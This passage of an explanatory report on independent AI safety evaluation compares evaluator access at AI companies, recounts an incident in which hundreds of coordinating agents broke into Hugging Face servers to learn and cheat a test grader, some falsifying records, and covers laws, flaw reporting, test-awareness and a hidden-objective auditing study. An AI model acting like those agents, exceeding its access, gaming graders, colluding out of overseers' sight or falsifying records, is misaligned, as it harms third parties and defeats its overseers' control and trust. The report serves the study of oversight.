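| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
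| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | A public report that can't cover internal-only models |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they made a real difference to the conclusions |

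Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and the Gujarat pollution trial gives good reason to value that. But an evaluator that needs the company's permission to return next year still risks losing its access.

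Critics said the programme was much smaller than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

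By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. The terms at least let Apollo complain in public, whereas clients who commissioned bias audits in New York could withhold them without anyone knowing.

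Wide access for outside assessors doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a wider right than the one in its October announcement. It said it aimed to withhold information that would help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and METR lists the important evidence it could not discuss, but readers still have to take METR's judgement on trust.

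Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Unlike a one-off visit, repeatable tests would allow a before-and-after comparison like the one that followed Gender Shades.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task. Many found a way to communicate, and within days hundreds had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the model library.

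OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment and spent six days on the premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported these findings:

- About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
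- They attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic grader worked, so that they could cheat it. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method.
- The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, all in small trials. In every case the investigators saw, the reasoning was about fooling the grader and not about fooling people.
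- About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also published its own report, but outsiders could establish some things more credibly than the company could. For example, they read raw transcripts and checked whether they had been given enough of them by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The first visit lasted only two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, and Wijk and colleagues substantially expanded and revised their account each time.

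The investigation was narrow in scope, however. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intruders got, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the planned repairs would work. METR has proposed that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge the repairs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The public therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about whether it could happen again.

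The investigators also depended on AI to read the files. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, produced well over a thousand pages of analysis for them. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They noticed no deliberate lies, but doubted they would have detected any.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), it concluded that models at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", running without permission in pursuit of their own goals, but were too clumsy at important parts of the process to do meaningful damage.

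The people conducting this scrutiny had apparently not anticipated that hundreds of agents would cooperate. Tests for scheming usually put a single agent in a staged situation, and Srinivasan and colleagues have since shown that one agent's behaviour is a poor guide to a team's. In this case, one agent set up the main message board, and more than 90% of the agents active on it during the attack soon joined in.

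Release documents also covered the wrong model at the wrong time. The GPT-5.6 Sol card came out the day after the message board appeared, and it could not have covered a research model that was never meant for release. OpenAI disclosed at a security conference in August that agents had been using such boards in training since May. There were therefore signs of trouble two months before the attack. Under its current pilot, Transluce could not publish a finding about a model like the one mainly responsible for the attack. Its unredacted report would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

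### What the law now requires

Three laws deal directly with the developers of the most powerful models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main target | General-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California |
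| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, keep technical documents for regulators | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework |
| Reporting incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
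| Timing | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws gives a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board the job of investigating every serious AI accident. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators but doesn't require them to involve any. The EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show compliance with the Act, asks for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions.

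These rules don't clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. Most incidents reportable under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this includes agents that tried to fool a grader during a hacking test. The EU's code calls for serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, but the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. That exemption may cover the research model, but probably not GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI released it.

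Developers can calculate in advance whether a model will meet a threshold based on training operations, but such a threshold can miss a capable model trained efficiently.

As of early December 2026, no fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models is publicly known, but regulators have become more active. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. It is too early to tell whether this will change how companies run their tests.

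### Reporting flaws to developers

Contracted evaluators are a small minority of the people who find faults in AI models. Any chatbot user may come across a fault, and often has no good way to report it. Shayne Longpre and co-authors (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, compare this with computer security, where companies routinely invite outsiders to report weaknesses and often pay them. An AI researcher who probes a model may instead lose their account or be threatened with legal action. Many developers' reporting schemes cover security holes but not other faults, such as dangerous medical advice.

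They make three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard form that identifies the system and version, explains how to reproduce the flaw and states who could be harmed, and they should follow agreed rules while testing.
- Developers should accept reports of every kind of flaw and promise not to punish people who follow the rules.
- A coordination centre should pass reports to every company affected, because a flaw in one model often exists in its competitors' models as well.

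In 2023, researchers found that they could make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, much as Buolamwini and Gebru had warned IBM and Microsoft before publishing Gender Shades. OpenAI blocked their method, but that didn't remove the memorised text from the model.

The proposals would cost developers little compared with hosting evaluators, and they would bring in reports of flaws that affect ordinary users. Nobody has yet shown that they reduce the number of flaws in AI products. A standard reporting form would make this easier to study, since researchers could count how many reported flaws a developer fixed, how long the fixes took and how many flaws came back in the next version.

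### Do present harms and severe risks need the same tools?

Researchers disagree about whether methods developed for hiring software and face recognition can deal with severe risks, such as a model that helps someone start a pandemic or one that its developer can't control. Many of the methods' developers think they can. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two colleagues responded to a public call for a pause in AI training by writing that AI was already causing harm, and that this harm came from the choices of people and companies. They wanted regulators to enforce transparency and accountability immediately. On this view, a government that can't make an employer publish a bias audit is unlikely to control a developer of superhuman software, and it will learn how by practising on easier cases.

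Some evidence suggests that the institutions do carry over. According to Wan and colleagues, their 2023 transparency index informed the EU's disclosure rules for general-purpose models. The flaw-reporting proposals cover insulting chatbots as well as dangerous ones. The Hugging Face attack also had some mundane causes, including impossible test questions and faulty isolation between agents. Raji and colleagues would recognise these as engineering failures.

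Many safety researchers reply that an audit needs something to measure. An auditor of a face-analysis program knows the right answer for every photograph, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model would sabotage its developer given a good opportunity. A model may also detect that it is being tested, and Apollo Research cites joint work with OpenAI in which this awareness changed how models behaved.

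Even an honest test can miss rare failures. If a developer runs n independent trials without a failure, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. After 10,000 such trials, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day if people use the model a million times a day. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that one failure doesn't cause others. The second assumption doesn't always hold. At OpenAI, a single agent's message board drew in more than a thousand agents.

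Ethics researchers have a good answer to part of this, which is that an investigator can explain a failure without having predicted it. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed mass cheating by cooperating agents from the records, although they had no ready-made measure of it. Aviation became safer largely through investigations of crashes that nobody had foreseen.

The safety researchers answer that learning from accidents works only if the accidents are survivable and the records are true. Some agents at OpenAI had begun to falsify their records. Deep access may not settle the matter either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

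Ethics researchers have long worried that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI already harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained greater. This is reassuring about public opinion, but it doesn't show whether such talk diverts research grants or lawmakers' time, which are more limited.

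Experiments can partly test whether auditors can find a danger that nobody has described to them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all identified the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Real cases will be harder, because these teams knew there was something to find and the goal was simple and deliberately planted. Still, the result suggests that limits on evaluators' access may matter as much as the lack of a ready-made test.
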